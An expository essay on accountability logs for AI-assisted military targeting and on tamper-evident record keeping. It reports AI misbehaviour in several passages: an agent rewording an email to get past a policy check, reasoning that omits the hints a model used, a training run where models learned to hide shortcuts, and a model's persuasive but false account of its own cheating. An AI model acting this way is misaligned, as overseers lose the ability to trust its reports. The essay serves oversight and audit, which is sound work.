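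Each entry should record **the result** of the decision, which may take days to establish. Until then, the field should read "unknown" and name the person who has to find out, because a blank could mean either that nobody was hurt or that nobody checked.

Australian defence research shows why the approval field needs so much detail. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended in 2022 that the country's defence department develop an accountability framework for decisions made by or with AI. They wanted it to address, among other questions, how much an approver must know about the origin of a recommendation before it is fair to hold that person accountable. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) later required an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI-enabled function, and written records of delegations and of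 transfers between officers. Its examples of such officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who are unlikely to be at the console when a missile is launched. An entry should therefore identify both the Accountable Officer and the approver, and link to the delegation that connects them. The policy does not specify how much the approver must know, but a saved screen would at least show what information was available to them.

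### An invented example

The entry below is invented, including every name, number and rule. A drone is flying at about 50 metres per second towards a substation at the edge of a town, and software recommends sending an interceptor. All times are in UTC.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and links | D-20417. Radar track T-5530; intelligence note N-310 on this type of drone; warning W-12 (hospital courier drones use this route from 08:00); standing order O-77; Accountable Officer's delegation A-6 |
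| Time and place | Detection at 06:41:07, 9 km east of the substation. Planned interception over farmland, 5 km east of it |
| Inputs | Radar, 1 second old; camera still, 9 seconds old; civil flight list, 22 minutes old; population map, 14 months old. Acoustic sensor: no data |
| Target database | Not used: moving target |
| Software | Planner 5.2.1; image model 31; settings file S-14; operator approval required |
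| Options | A: interceptor from north site, over farmland, score 0.81. B: interceptor from south site, over houses, 0.64. C: gun at substation, over houses, 0.40. D: no action; drone arrives at 06:44:07 |
| Confidence | Attack drone 0.93; courier drone 0.05; other 0.02. Last check against real flights: March |
| Expected civilian harm | A: 0 to 1 injured by debris. B: 2 to 6 injured. C: 1 to 4 injured. D: up to 3 staff killed; no power for a hospital and 9,000 homes |
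| Rules and limits | Rule 4.2 (confidence of at least 0.90): met. Rule 6.1 (no interception over houses if another option exists): excludes B and C |
| Approval | Operator 27, under O-77. Track on screen from 06:41:09; recommendation 06:41:15; approval 06:41:34. Opened camera still for 6 seconds; did not open W-12. Screen copy P-9902. No override. Reason: "Shape and speed match N-310. Fields look empty." |
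| Order sent | 06:41:35, north site: launch one interceptor at T-5530. Acknowledged 06:41:36 |
| Result (added later) | Hit at 06:42:25. Police found debris at 07:30: one shed roof damaged, nobody hurt. Wreckage confirms attack drone |

This interception went well, but the entry shows that the operator approved it without opening the warning about courier drones. That made no difference at 06:41, but the same omission at 08:15 could have stopped a hospital's blood delivery.

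Suppose software recommends sending four armed officers to a flat to detain a man suspected of launching the drone. The inputs, such as an informant's report, a phone's location and an address register, are days or months old rather than seconds old. A wanted-persons list replaces the target database, and the entry needs the legal basis for the detention and its expiry date. It also needs separate confidence figures for whether this is the right man and whether he lives there, because officers can enter the right flat and detain his brother by mistake. The options include issuing a summons, sending unarmed officers and waiting until he goes out.

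Expected harm now includes harm to any children in the flat and to the suspect, whom the officers are supposed to bring out alive. The order field should contain the full briefing, since officers who expect a gun will behave differently at the door. The result field stays open for longer, to record whom the officers found, what force they used, how long they held the suspect and whether a court released him. The approver probably has an hour to decide, so the entry can require a proper written reason.

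### A useless entry and its repair

A shorter record of the same interception might read: "06:41. Hostile drone near town. High confidence. Engaged in accordance with the rules. Target destroyed." This consists entirely of conclusions that a reviewer cannot check, even though it looks more informative than a bare "approved".

A corrected version would read: "Image model 31 scored track T-5530 at 0.93 for attack drone, using radar 1 second old and a still 9 seconds old. Rule 4.2 requires 0.90. Operator 27 saw options A to D and approved A after 19 seconds. Police found the wreckage at 07:30." This version replaces each conclusion with a fact and its source, so the reviewer can rerun the model on the still, look up the rule and ask the police.

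The repair works only if the system captured those facts at the time. Nian and colleagues point out that people reconstructing events later cannot add fields that nobody captured. An officer who rewrites the short entry a month later can write fuller sentences, but will be relying on memory.

### Capturing reasons before the action

The officer's reason for a strike should be logged before the weapon is released, because people tend to remember their reasons differently once they know the outcome. If the building turns out to have been a barracks, the officer's account may omit earlier doubts. If it was a clinic, the officer has a strong incentive to recall more evidence than there was. Logging the reason beforehand does not ensure that it is the real one.

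A program that logs an action only afterwards may leave no record if it crashes partway through. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes an audit trail in which the program makes one entry before each action and another if the action fails, which reduces performance somewhat. A munition that destroys itself may leave only the entry made beforehand.

Nineteen seconds is too short to write a full explanation. A workable compromise is to give a short reason before release, chosen from a list or spoken aloud, and a fuller statement afterwards. The statement should be a separate record with its own time and author. Solozobov's format seals the original entry and adds all late information as linked records. When an air-defence system is set to fire automatically, the person who switches on the automatic mode should give the reason when doing so.

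### Refusals and near misses

A log that covers only dispatches can make a bad approval look sound. Nian and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary message from one that got around the rule. In a targeting cell, one officer might refuse a strike on a house at noon, and the software might offer the same house to another officer at two o'clock under a new category. The second officer's entry would look normal to a reviewer who could not see the earlier refusal.

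Recording refusals also helps reviewers judge whether officers check recommendations before approving them. An officer who approved all 400 recommendations may not have been checking them, although they may simply have been better than those given to an officer who approved 310 of 400. Near misses, such as an abort two seconds before impact, also need entries, as do decisions not to dispatch anything. If software labels an attack drone as a bird and the substation burns, investigators will need to examine the decision not to dispatch.

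Recording everything the software discards could overwhelm the log, since a radar may register thousands of birds in a night. It is reasonable to make a full entry for each recommendation that reaches a person, each refusal, each attempt that a rule blocks and each abort. For objects that the software dismisses earlier, counts and a random sample may be enough, with the sensor data kept for a few days in case one of the objects turns out to have been a threat. The log should also mark when each approval step starts and ends. Otherwise, as Nian and colleagues note, a missing step may mean either that it did not happen or that the system failed to record it.

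### Identifiers that link separate systems

Each site, track and person needs one identifier that every system uses, and each log entry needs the identifiers of the notes and warnings that applied. The facts behind a dispatch decision are rarely stored in one place. The target database might list a building by number, the intelligence system might file notes under a village name, and an aid agency's warning might give a street address. An analyst's written doubts about a target can't help an approver if nothing links them to the number on the approver's screen.

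A prototype for the US Space Systems Command assesses whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends responses, using programs from many contributors. According to *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System* (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, 2025), the operator saw only the final recommendation, not the chain of programs behind it. In the paper's design, the programs send messages through a shared channel, and each message carries its own identifier and those of the messages it drew on, so an engineer can trace a bad recommendation back to the program or data that caused it. For data from outside the system, the message also stores the exact query and a digital fingerprint of the source, because the same query may later return something different.

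This traces only programs that use the shared channel, and in early 2025 the developers still had to connect all of them. It would also miss a warning that arrived by phone unless someone entered it. Links show only what someone found, so if an entry has no linked warning, a reviewer cannot tell whether none existed or nobody looked. The entry should therefore list the systems the software searched, including those that returned nothing.

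### How much raw data to keep

Most of these fields are cheap to store. At 5 megabytes each, 1,000 entries a day add up to about 1.8 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents in business. Its sample entry is under forty lines long, and the system writes one each time an agent hands work to another.

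Video needs far more storage. At 5 megabits a second, 5 megabytes holds only eight seconds of video. Ten minutes for each entry would come to 375 megabytes, or about 137 terabytes a year for the same 1,000 entries a day. A military can afford to store that much, but a ship or a forward post with a poor radio link may be unable to send it.

Each log entry should contain the original image the model received, not just a summary such as "vehicle with launcher, no civilians visible". To check whether the model mistook a crane for a launcher, a reviewer has to give it the same image, and a summary may already contain the mistake. A digital fingerprint of the image can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can rebuild the image from it.

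A sensible minimum is to keep the input the software processed, which may be twenty frames rather than the whole flight, and a working copy of the model. The surrounding video can be deleted sooner unless someone reports a casualty or makes a complaint. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail based on risk, the lowest of which does not require the inputs. That level might suit the routine repositioning of an unarmed drone, but any dispatch that could lead to someone being killed or detained should be logged at the highest level.

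### Does logging slow operators?

During the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missile batteries had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against portable ones because they thought these might shut the system down unexpectedly, according to *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, a report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data showed that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. The US Army received this warning two weeks before a Scud missile killed 28 Americans at Dhahran. The battery there had been running for more than 100 hours and looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that nobody could say with any precision how well the Patriot had worked in the war, because the Army had not collected performance data.

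Current software adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a system that checks each of an AI agent's actions against policy before the agent takes it, and makes a signed record of it. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of actions it was no more than about 23 milliseconds. The drone in the invented example would travel just over a metre in that time. The tests used office-style tasks on ordinary computers, so the delay might be longer on a weapon's own processor.

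The same system wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless actions. This would be a serious fault in air defence, and is a reason to keep recording separate from blocking. If the log fails while a missile is inbound, the battery should fire and the system should mark the gap. A planned strike or an arrest can usually wait until the log works again.

The larger burden falls on people. Gaetjens and colleagues warn that too much information overwhelms operators, and a form with twelve boxes would too. But software can fill in every field in the example except the operator's reason and parts of the result. The operator would have to write only one sentence before a use of force.

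### The log as an intelligence target

An enemy who read the example entry would learn that the acoustic sensor was down, that the software needs a score of 0.90 and that interceptors avoid houses. With a few hundred such entries, the enemy could plan a route. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that systems which trace AI agents support redaction, limits on how long they keep data, or summaries in place of full records. If the system redacted or summarised an entry when making it, the force's own investigators would lose the evidence too.

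It is better to keep the full entry and restrict what each reader receives. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this selective disclosure in the traceability framework on which Pratti and colleagues based their design. An organisation shares the chain of records that another party needs and protects the sensitive details. A court could see when a warning arrived and that the operator did not open it, without learning which sensor or informant it came from. Storing the raw images separately from the entries would also mean that a thief who got into one store did not automatically have the other.

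Operators also have reason to worry about the log, because it would show how long each of them looked at each target. Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether personnel departments might use such data to assess staff. Replacing names with code numbers, such as "Operator 27", helps somewhat, provided that an investigator can still identify the operator.

None of this removes the risk that detailed entries will be stolen, so a force has to guard them as carefully as its target lists. Discarding the log would protect less than it appears to, however, because the force already holds most of the same secrets in its sensors, databases and planning software.

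## Whether the logged reason is the real reason

Software and operators can fill in every field of a log entry and still record a reason that did not produce the decision. How easily a reviewer can detect this depends on the kind of software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. Explanations also differ by type. A program that applies written rules can give its exact reason, while an explanation of an image classifier's score is only an estimate. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that omits the factor that decided its answer.

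### Planners that follow rules

Decision-support programs date from the 1970s, and the early ones relied heavily on decision trees, which are long chains of if-then questions. A program that assigns weapons or vehicles can use a decision tree or search for the option with the best score. In both cases the reason for an assignment is the calculation itself, which anyone with the program and its inputs can repeat.

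In the invented drone interception, the planner scored the north site at 0.81 and the south site at 0.64, and rule 6.1 excluded the south site. A replay should give the same scores and exclusion. If the south site comes first in the replay, the record is incomplete, or someone has altered the record or the program.

Replaying a decision exactly requires more than the inputs the operator saw, because the result may also depend on which interceptors were already busy or on a random starting point for the search. Some optimising programs stop after a fixed time and return the best plan found so far, so a faster computer may find a better plan during replay than the battery's computer found at the time. Engineers can avoid most of these problems by logging the program's full state and random starting number, and by limiting the search to a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed time.

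A rerun that matches the log perfectly does not show that the inputs were true. If the target database lists a clinic as a barracks, the planner will recommend the same strike every time the reviewer runs it.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier turns pixels into a score through millions of small calculations, and it contains no rule that a reviewer could look up. Engineers can produce an explanation afterwards, often a heat map of the parts of the image that seem to have affected the score most. Different methods can produce different maps for the same image.

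Some heat maps reveal very little about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained model's internal values with random ones, which erased what it had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. A map that highlights a vehicle's gun barrel can therefore look convincing even if the barrel played no part in the score.

Covering the barrel with a grey patch and running the model again is a more direct test. If the score stays at 0.93, the model can produce that score without the barrel. A fall to 0.40 is harder to interpret, because the patch may be unlike anything in the training images and could lower the score by itself. The log should therefore record the image and score as facts and label any heat map as an estimate.

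### Language models

Suppliers advertise language models for drafting military reports, briefings and explanations, according to Wood and colleagues. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors, lets users ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. If a language model is only describing what another program recommended, a reviewer can ignore the description and check the other program. A recommendation that the language model made itself is harder to check.

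Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers often test whether it is one by planting a hint. In the version that *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option other than the model's first answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

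In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models mention the hints they use to answer questions. They used six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation was not evidence of a faithful one.

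In a targeting cell, the hint might be an earlier analyst's label on a file, such as "suspected launch site". A model could follow the label but cite the shape of the roof and the tyre tracks outside as its reasons. A reviewer could then examine the roof closely without learning that the label had determined the model's answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can leave out a hint the model used and still be faithful, since no short text can describe everything a model computes. Its experiments used small models, but this is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false. It matters less for a justification log, because a reviewer needs to know what made the difference to the decision, and an entry that omits this is of little use even if every sentence in it is true.

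Researchers also alter the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the reasoning, the text probably did not produce it. The results depend on the model and the task. In one reviewed study, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers tried only one kind of hint. The models in the Anthropic study are also long out of date. No general percentage therefore applies to a targeting model, and a force would have to test the version it uses on its own tasks.

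### Grading reasons on how they read

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a clear example of what can happen when training penalises what a model writes in its reasoning. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the model's written reasoning affected its grade. The model lost points when it openly stated that it was taking a shortcut, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

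During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a good measure of actual shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

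Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. An inspector of dispatch decisions could make the same mistake. Suppose she rejects every entry whose stated reason mentions an old image, and the supplier uses her verdicts to train the next version. A year later the entries may no longer mention old images, even though the software still relies on them. She should instead grade the age of the image, which the software records separately, and keep her opinion of the wording out of the training data. If a stated reason reveals a bad practice, engineers should fix the practice without changing the text.

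A model's well-written account of its own work can mislead even a careful reader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on tasks. Automatic graders flagged some solutions as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice first took the flags for errors. On closer inspection, the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the model's code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Some models also have considerable control over what their written reasoning shows, which makes an innocent-looking account even weaker evidence.

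### Why people approve

The approver's stated reason may not be the real one either. Operators sometimes rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator might approve a strike because the software recommended it, but write "shape and speed match" in the log. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject software's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

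Automation bias contributed to two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to have made people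 more deferential. But the participants were members of the public, and changing an answer was sometimes right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

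Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful because it probably includes people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had no reason to change their answer. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet they count 516 cadet trials, which is almost exactly the total number of easier trials with AI advice.

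*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides the closest test to real targeting. It reports two experiments that tested a replica of a military targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

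This result complicates log design, because if explanations make people more willing to accept a recommendation, false ones might too. The experiments did not test for that. A reader commenting on Schneier's post also pointed out that, in the paper's tables, vengefulness towards the adversary was associated with higher approval rates, and officers are unlikely to log vengefulness as a reason.

People can also be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed participants short videos of a person emerging with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some videos carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether people decided correctly. Yet when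 the picture was blurred and the label was wrong, participants reported in 45% of cases that the label had affected their decision negatively. They also remained very confident in wrong decisions. The experiment may have missed a small effect, but reviewers have good reason not to treat an operator's confidence or honest recollection as proof of what drove the decision.

The Houston Herald describes an online experiment in which people reversed their first identification of a target more than half the time when an AI disagreed. On balance, though, the recent military studies give little support to the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever the software proposes. However, the participants knew they were in a study, and nobody's life depended on their answers. None of these experiments tested how people decide after hundreds of approvals in a night shift, under a commander who wants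 more targets.

*Black Box Warfare* cites reports that, during the war in Gaza, many Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the main decision was the choice of confidence level, and a reviewer who examined only the operators' individual approvals would miss it.

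Even a careful approver can choose only from the options the software shows. War on the Rocks (2026) describes an extreme case, the "triage trap", in which software filters out the competing possibilities and presents a single best target.

### Checks a reviewer can run

**Replay** is the natural first check, but many AI models do not replay exactly. Some choose their words partly at random. Engineers can switch this off, but small differences remain because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. A computer that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 0.4 to 100 and then added another 0.4, but 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Chips that run AI models split sums into many parts, and the order in which they add those parts can change with the number of requests the system is handling.

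Doing the same calculations in a different order might move a classifier's score from 0.9001 to 0.8999, which matters only if the threshold is 0.90. In a language model, a difference that small can change one word, and then the text that follows. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, report that they sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. Once they fixed the order of the calculations, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. A military buyer could require that the order be fixed in this way.

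Without such a fix, a reviewer should run the model many times and count how often it recommends the strike. The logged recommendation was typical if the count is 97 out of 100, but close to a coin toss if it is 55, and the approver should have known that. Even a rerun that matched the log exactly would not show that the stated reason is the real one, because the model may leave out the same hint every time.

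Changing one input tests the logged reason more directly. The reviewer could delete the label "suspected launch site", leave the images unchanged and run the model again. If the recommendation disappears, the label mattered, whatever the logged reason was. If the model's output varies from run to run, the reviewer has to compare many runs with the label to many without it.

This check can miss a reason when another reason would have been enough by itself. In the drone example, removing rule 6.1 does not change the decision, because the north site still has the higher score. Lowering the north site's score to 0.60 does not change it either, because the rule still excludes the south site. A reviewer who tried one change at a time might conclude that neither the rule nor the score mattered. With both changes made together, the system sends the interceptor from the south site.

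Nobody can rerun an officer's decision in this way. A force could give its operators deliberately wrong recommendations during exercises, much as Kahn and colleagues did with the cadets, and record how many they catch. The results would show how a unit tends to behave, but not why a particular officer approved a particular strike.

**Comparing the stated reason with the data opened** works for people as well as software. The operator in the drone example wrote that the shape and speed matched intelligence note N-310, but the entry does not list N-310 among the items opened. A reviewer should ask about this without assuming wrongdoing, since the operator may have read the note at a briefing that morning. The reverse problem is harder to detect, because a file can be open on a screen without anyone reading it, and an officer can open the right files after making up their mind.

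Recorded data can also contradict what people believed they saw. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings showed it was climbing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected correct information from the Aegis system. The recordings revealed the error, but they could not show whether the crew members who reported a descent had misread the display, misheard a colleague or seen what they expected to see.

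Reviewers can search every entry in the log for identical wording with little effort. If 200 approvals contain the phrase "activity consistent with hostile use", the reviewer should check whether the evidence was as similar as the wording. Finding the same phrase on an entry with clear video and on one with no video suggests that somebody pasted it. Repetition alone proves little, especially if operators choose their reasons from a list.

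Varied wording in logged reasons proves even less now that a language model can write 200 versions of the same sentence. A reviewer should therefore look for details specific to one case, such as a vehicle's position or the time of a radio call, and check them against the recorded inputs. Accurate details show that the writer, or the software, had access to the evidence, but not that the evidence determined the decision.

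## Protecting the log against alteration, deletion and gaps

A reviewer can test the stated reason for a decision only against records that have survived unchanged since it was made. In recent cases from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, people disputed, deleted or mislaid records of lethal operations, and none of these cases involved breaking cryptography.

### Three records that failed

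In March 2019 a US special operations task force called in an air strike on a crowd at Baghuz, the last town the Islamic State held in Syria. RallyPoint's *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians*, a repost of a New York Times investigation, quotes an email that an Air Force lawyer, Dean Korsak, sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee two years later. Korsak accused a unit of deliberately falsifying its strike log and said it was "clearly seeking to cover up the incidents".

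The task force had justified the strike as self-defence. Another drone was filming the area, and Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reports that people who saw its footage told the Times that two or three men with rifles were near the crowd but did not seem to be attacking anyone. In a chat log, analysts who watched the footage mentioned women, children and a man with a gun, but no active combat. Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike Annotated* notes that an evaluator for the Pentagon's inspector general obtained video from several drones but could not find the task force's own video. US Central Command acknowledged the strike and defended it as lawful. A later Army review, which the Pentagon summarised in May 2022, found breaches of the reporting rules but no intent to conceal.

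If Korsak was right, the threat was a false entry by someone entitled to write in the log. A technical seal cannot detect such an entry, because it protects true and false entries alike. Other people's records of the same period raised the doubts about the task force's account. A force should therefore seal each unit's records separately and immediately, so that nobody can later alter them to agree.

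Military police investigating alleged killings by British special forces in Afghanistan wanted to copy a server at the forces' headquarters. According to the BBC, headquarters agreed in writing that nobody would modify or delete data while moving it to a new system. In 2016 a contractor then ran SDelete, a program that overwrites previously deleted files so that nobody can recover them. The contractor said this avoided copying unneeded data. The lead investigator wrote that the deletion was either an error within headquarters or an attempt to keep the data from the police. He also noted that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop in 2010, the day before the police could recover it.

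Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action' over special forces data* reports that the senior investigating officer recorded an instruction in January 2017 not to recover the data or act on its deletion. Counsel to the public inquiry now examining the affair left open whether the deletion was a cover-up or a migration error. The Ministry of Defence told the BBC it would await the inquiry's outcome before commenting further.

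The ministry had also told the inquiry that the server had no back-up drives. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Chair's update* (2025) reports that the inquiry learned where such drives were and seized several terabytes of data from special forces locations. The inquiry team then made a secure master copy and a separate working copy. These copies protect the data from the time of copying onwards, but they cannot show that the drives were unaltered before then unless somebody recorded a fingerprint of them years earlier. The threat was a custodian who fully controlled the only copy that investigators knew about, and a written promise did nothing to limit that control.

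A log needs an index of where every copy is, and somebody should regularly try to retrieve a few old entries, because a record can survive and still be impossible to find when it is needed. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosions killed at least 70 civilians. The defence ministry thought its video of the strike was lost, and an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, finished its report in January 2025 without it. Later that year the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told parliament that the ministry had found footage. *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* (Barker, 2026) describes a similar problem in Britain on a larger scale. The Ministry of Defence apologised to the Afghanistan inquiry for delays in explaining the sudden appearance of 97 million more documents, and it thought about 1,200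 of them might be relevant.

### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

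Nobody can calculate a log entry from its hash, but an outsider can guess it. If they have the hash and know everything in the entry except whether the officer approved or refused, they can hash both versions and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The example below is invented, with hashes shortened to four characters.

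| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patrol boat 4 sent to harbour | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Strike on site 118 approved; newest image 26 hours old | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | Strike on site 121 refused | b09a | 41d7 |
| 4 | Drone 9 recalled | 41d7 | e652 |

If someone later changes "26 hours" to "2 hours", the hash of entry 2 becomes 5f33, but entry 3 still contains b09a. A program that checks the chain detects the change because the two hashes don't match.

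A more careful forger would also put 5f33 into entry 3, recalculate its hash, put the result into entry 4 and recalculate again. The chain would then be consistent, ending in 19bd instead of e652, and only someone who had noted e652 earlier could tell. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test in which writing a chained entry took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a million entries in under a minute. A hash chain that only one organisation holds therefore gives little protection against that organisation.

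The chain also leaves its last entry unprotected, because no later entry contains that entry's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain exposed the change at every position except the log's last entry.

### Trees and inclusion proofs

To check entry 2 against the final hash of a chain, a reviewer also needs data from every entry after it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The program hashes the four entries separately to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D together to get CD, and AB and CD together to get a single hash, the root.

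An inclusion proof for entry 2 consists of A, the hash of entry 1, and CD, the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The reviewer hashes entry 2 to get B, combines it with A to get AB, combines that with CD, and compares the result with the trusted root. The proof contains two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each they take up 640 bytes. A court could use such a proof to confirm that the record of one strike was in the log without receiving any of the other entries.

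When a hash tree has an odd number of hashes, some programs use the last one twice, so a log of three entries has the same root as a four-entry log that repeats the third entry. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, avoids this ambiguity by signing the number of entries along with the root.

### Signed checkpoints and outside witnesses

A checkpoint is a short signed statement of what the log contained at a given moment. In Beshane's design it includes the root, the entry count, the numbers and times of the first and last entries, and the hash of the previous checkpoint. The logging system signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A reviewer has to get the public key from an independent source, because a forger who replaced the log could also supply a new key with it.

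A signature shows that the holder of a key signed a statement, but it does not stop the holder from signing two versions of the log, one for the inspector and one for the court. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this, each version passed every check on its own, and only comparison with a root published earlier exposed the second version.

Witnesses can make that comparison. A witness is a body that receives every checkpoint, confirms that the new log contains all of the old one, and adds its own signature. It has to be outside the chain of command, because five witnesses who answer to the same minister may all give in to the same pressure. The choice of witnesses also depends on who will review the log.

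Suppose a checkpoint is valid only if four of five witnesses sign it. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If only three signatures were required, one dishonest or hacked witness could be enough to make both versions valid. Requiring four signatures still lets the system work when one witness is offline.

A witness that stores one 200-byte checkpoint every minute needs only about 105 megabytes a year, and the checkpoints disclose no details of any strike. But hashes cannot restore destroyed records. A witness who had held only hashes of the files on the British server could have proved that some were missing, without knowing what they had contained. At least one body outside the unit should therefore hold a full encrypted copy.

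### Changing keys and write-once storage

An enemy may capture a logging device, or an insider may steal its key. Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 method limits the damage by changing the key after every entry. The device and an outside server start with the same secret key. The device uses this key to calculate a code for the first entry, then hashes it to make the next key and erases the old one.

A thief who takes the device after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. The thief can hash that key to get the later keys and forge entries from 501 onwards, but nobody can reverse the hash to recover key 500. The server can recreate every key from the first and check every entry's code. The method works only if the device erases its old keys and the server is outside the control of anyone who might want to rewrite the log, because whoever controls the server could forge entries too.

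Write-once storage is meant to prevent changes rather than reveal them. Some optical disks can physically be written only once. Other systems use ordinary disks with software that blocks deletion before a set date. This helps only if no local administrator can change the clock or override the software. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. Anyone with physical access to the disk can still destroy it, so a second copy is needed elsewhere.

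### False entries and missing entries

None of these methods can establish that an entry was true when it was recorded. If an officer sees civilians but types "no civilians seen", the false entry will still pass every cryptographic check. Entries made false by a wrong clock or a faulty sensor will also pass.

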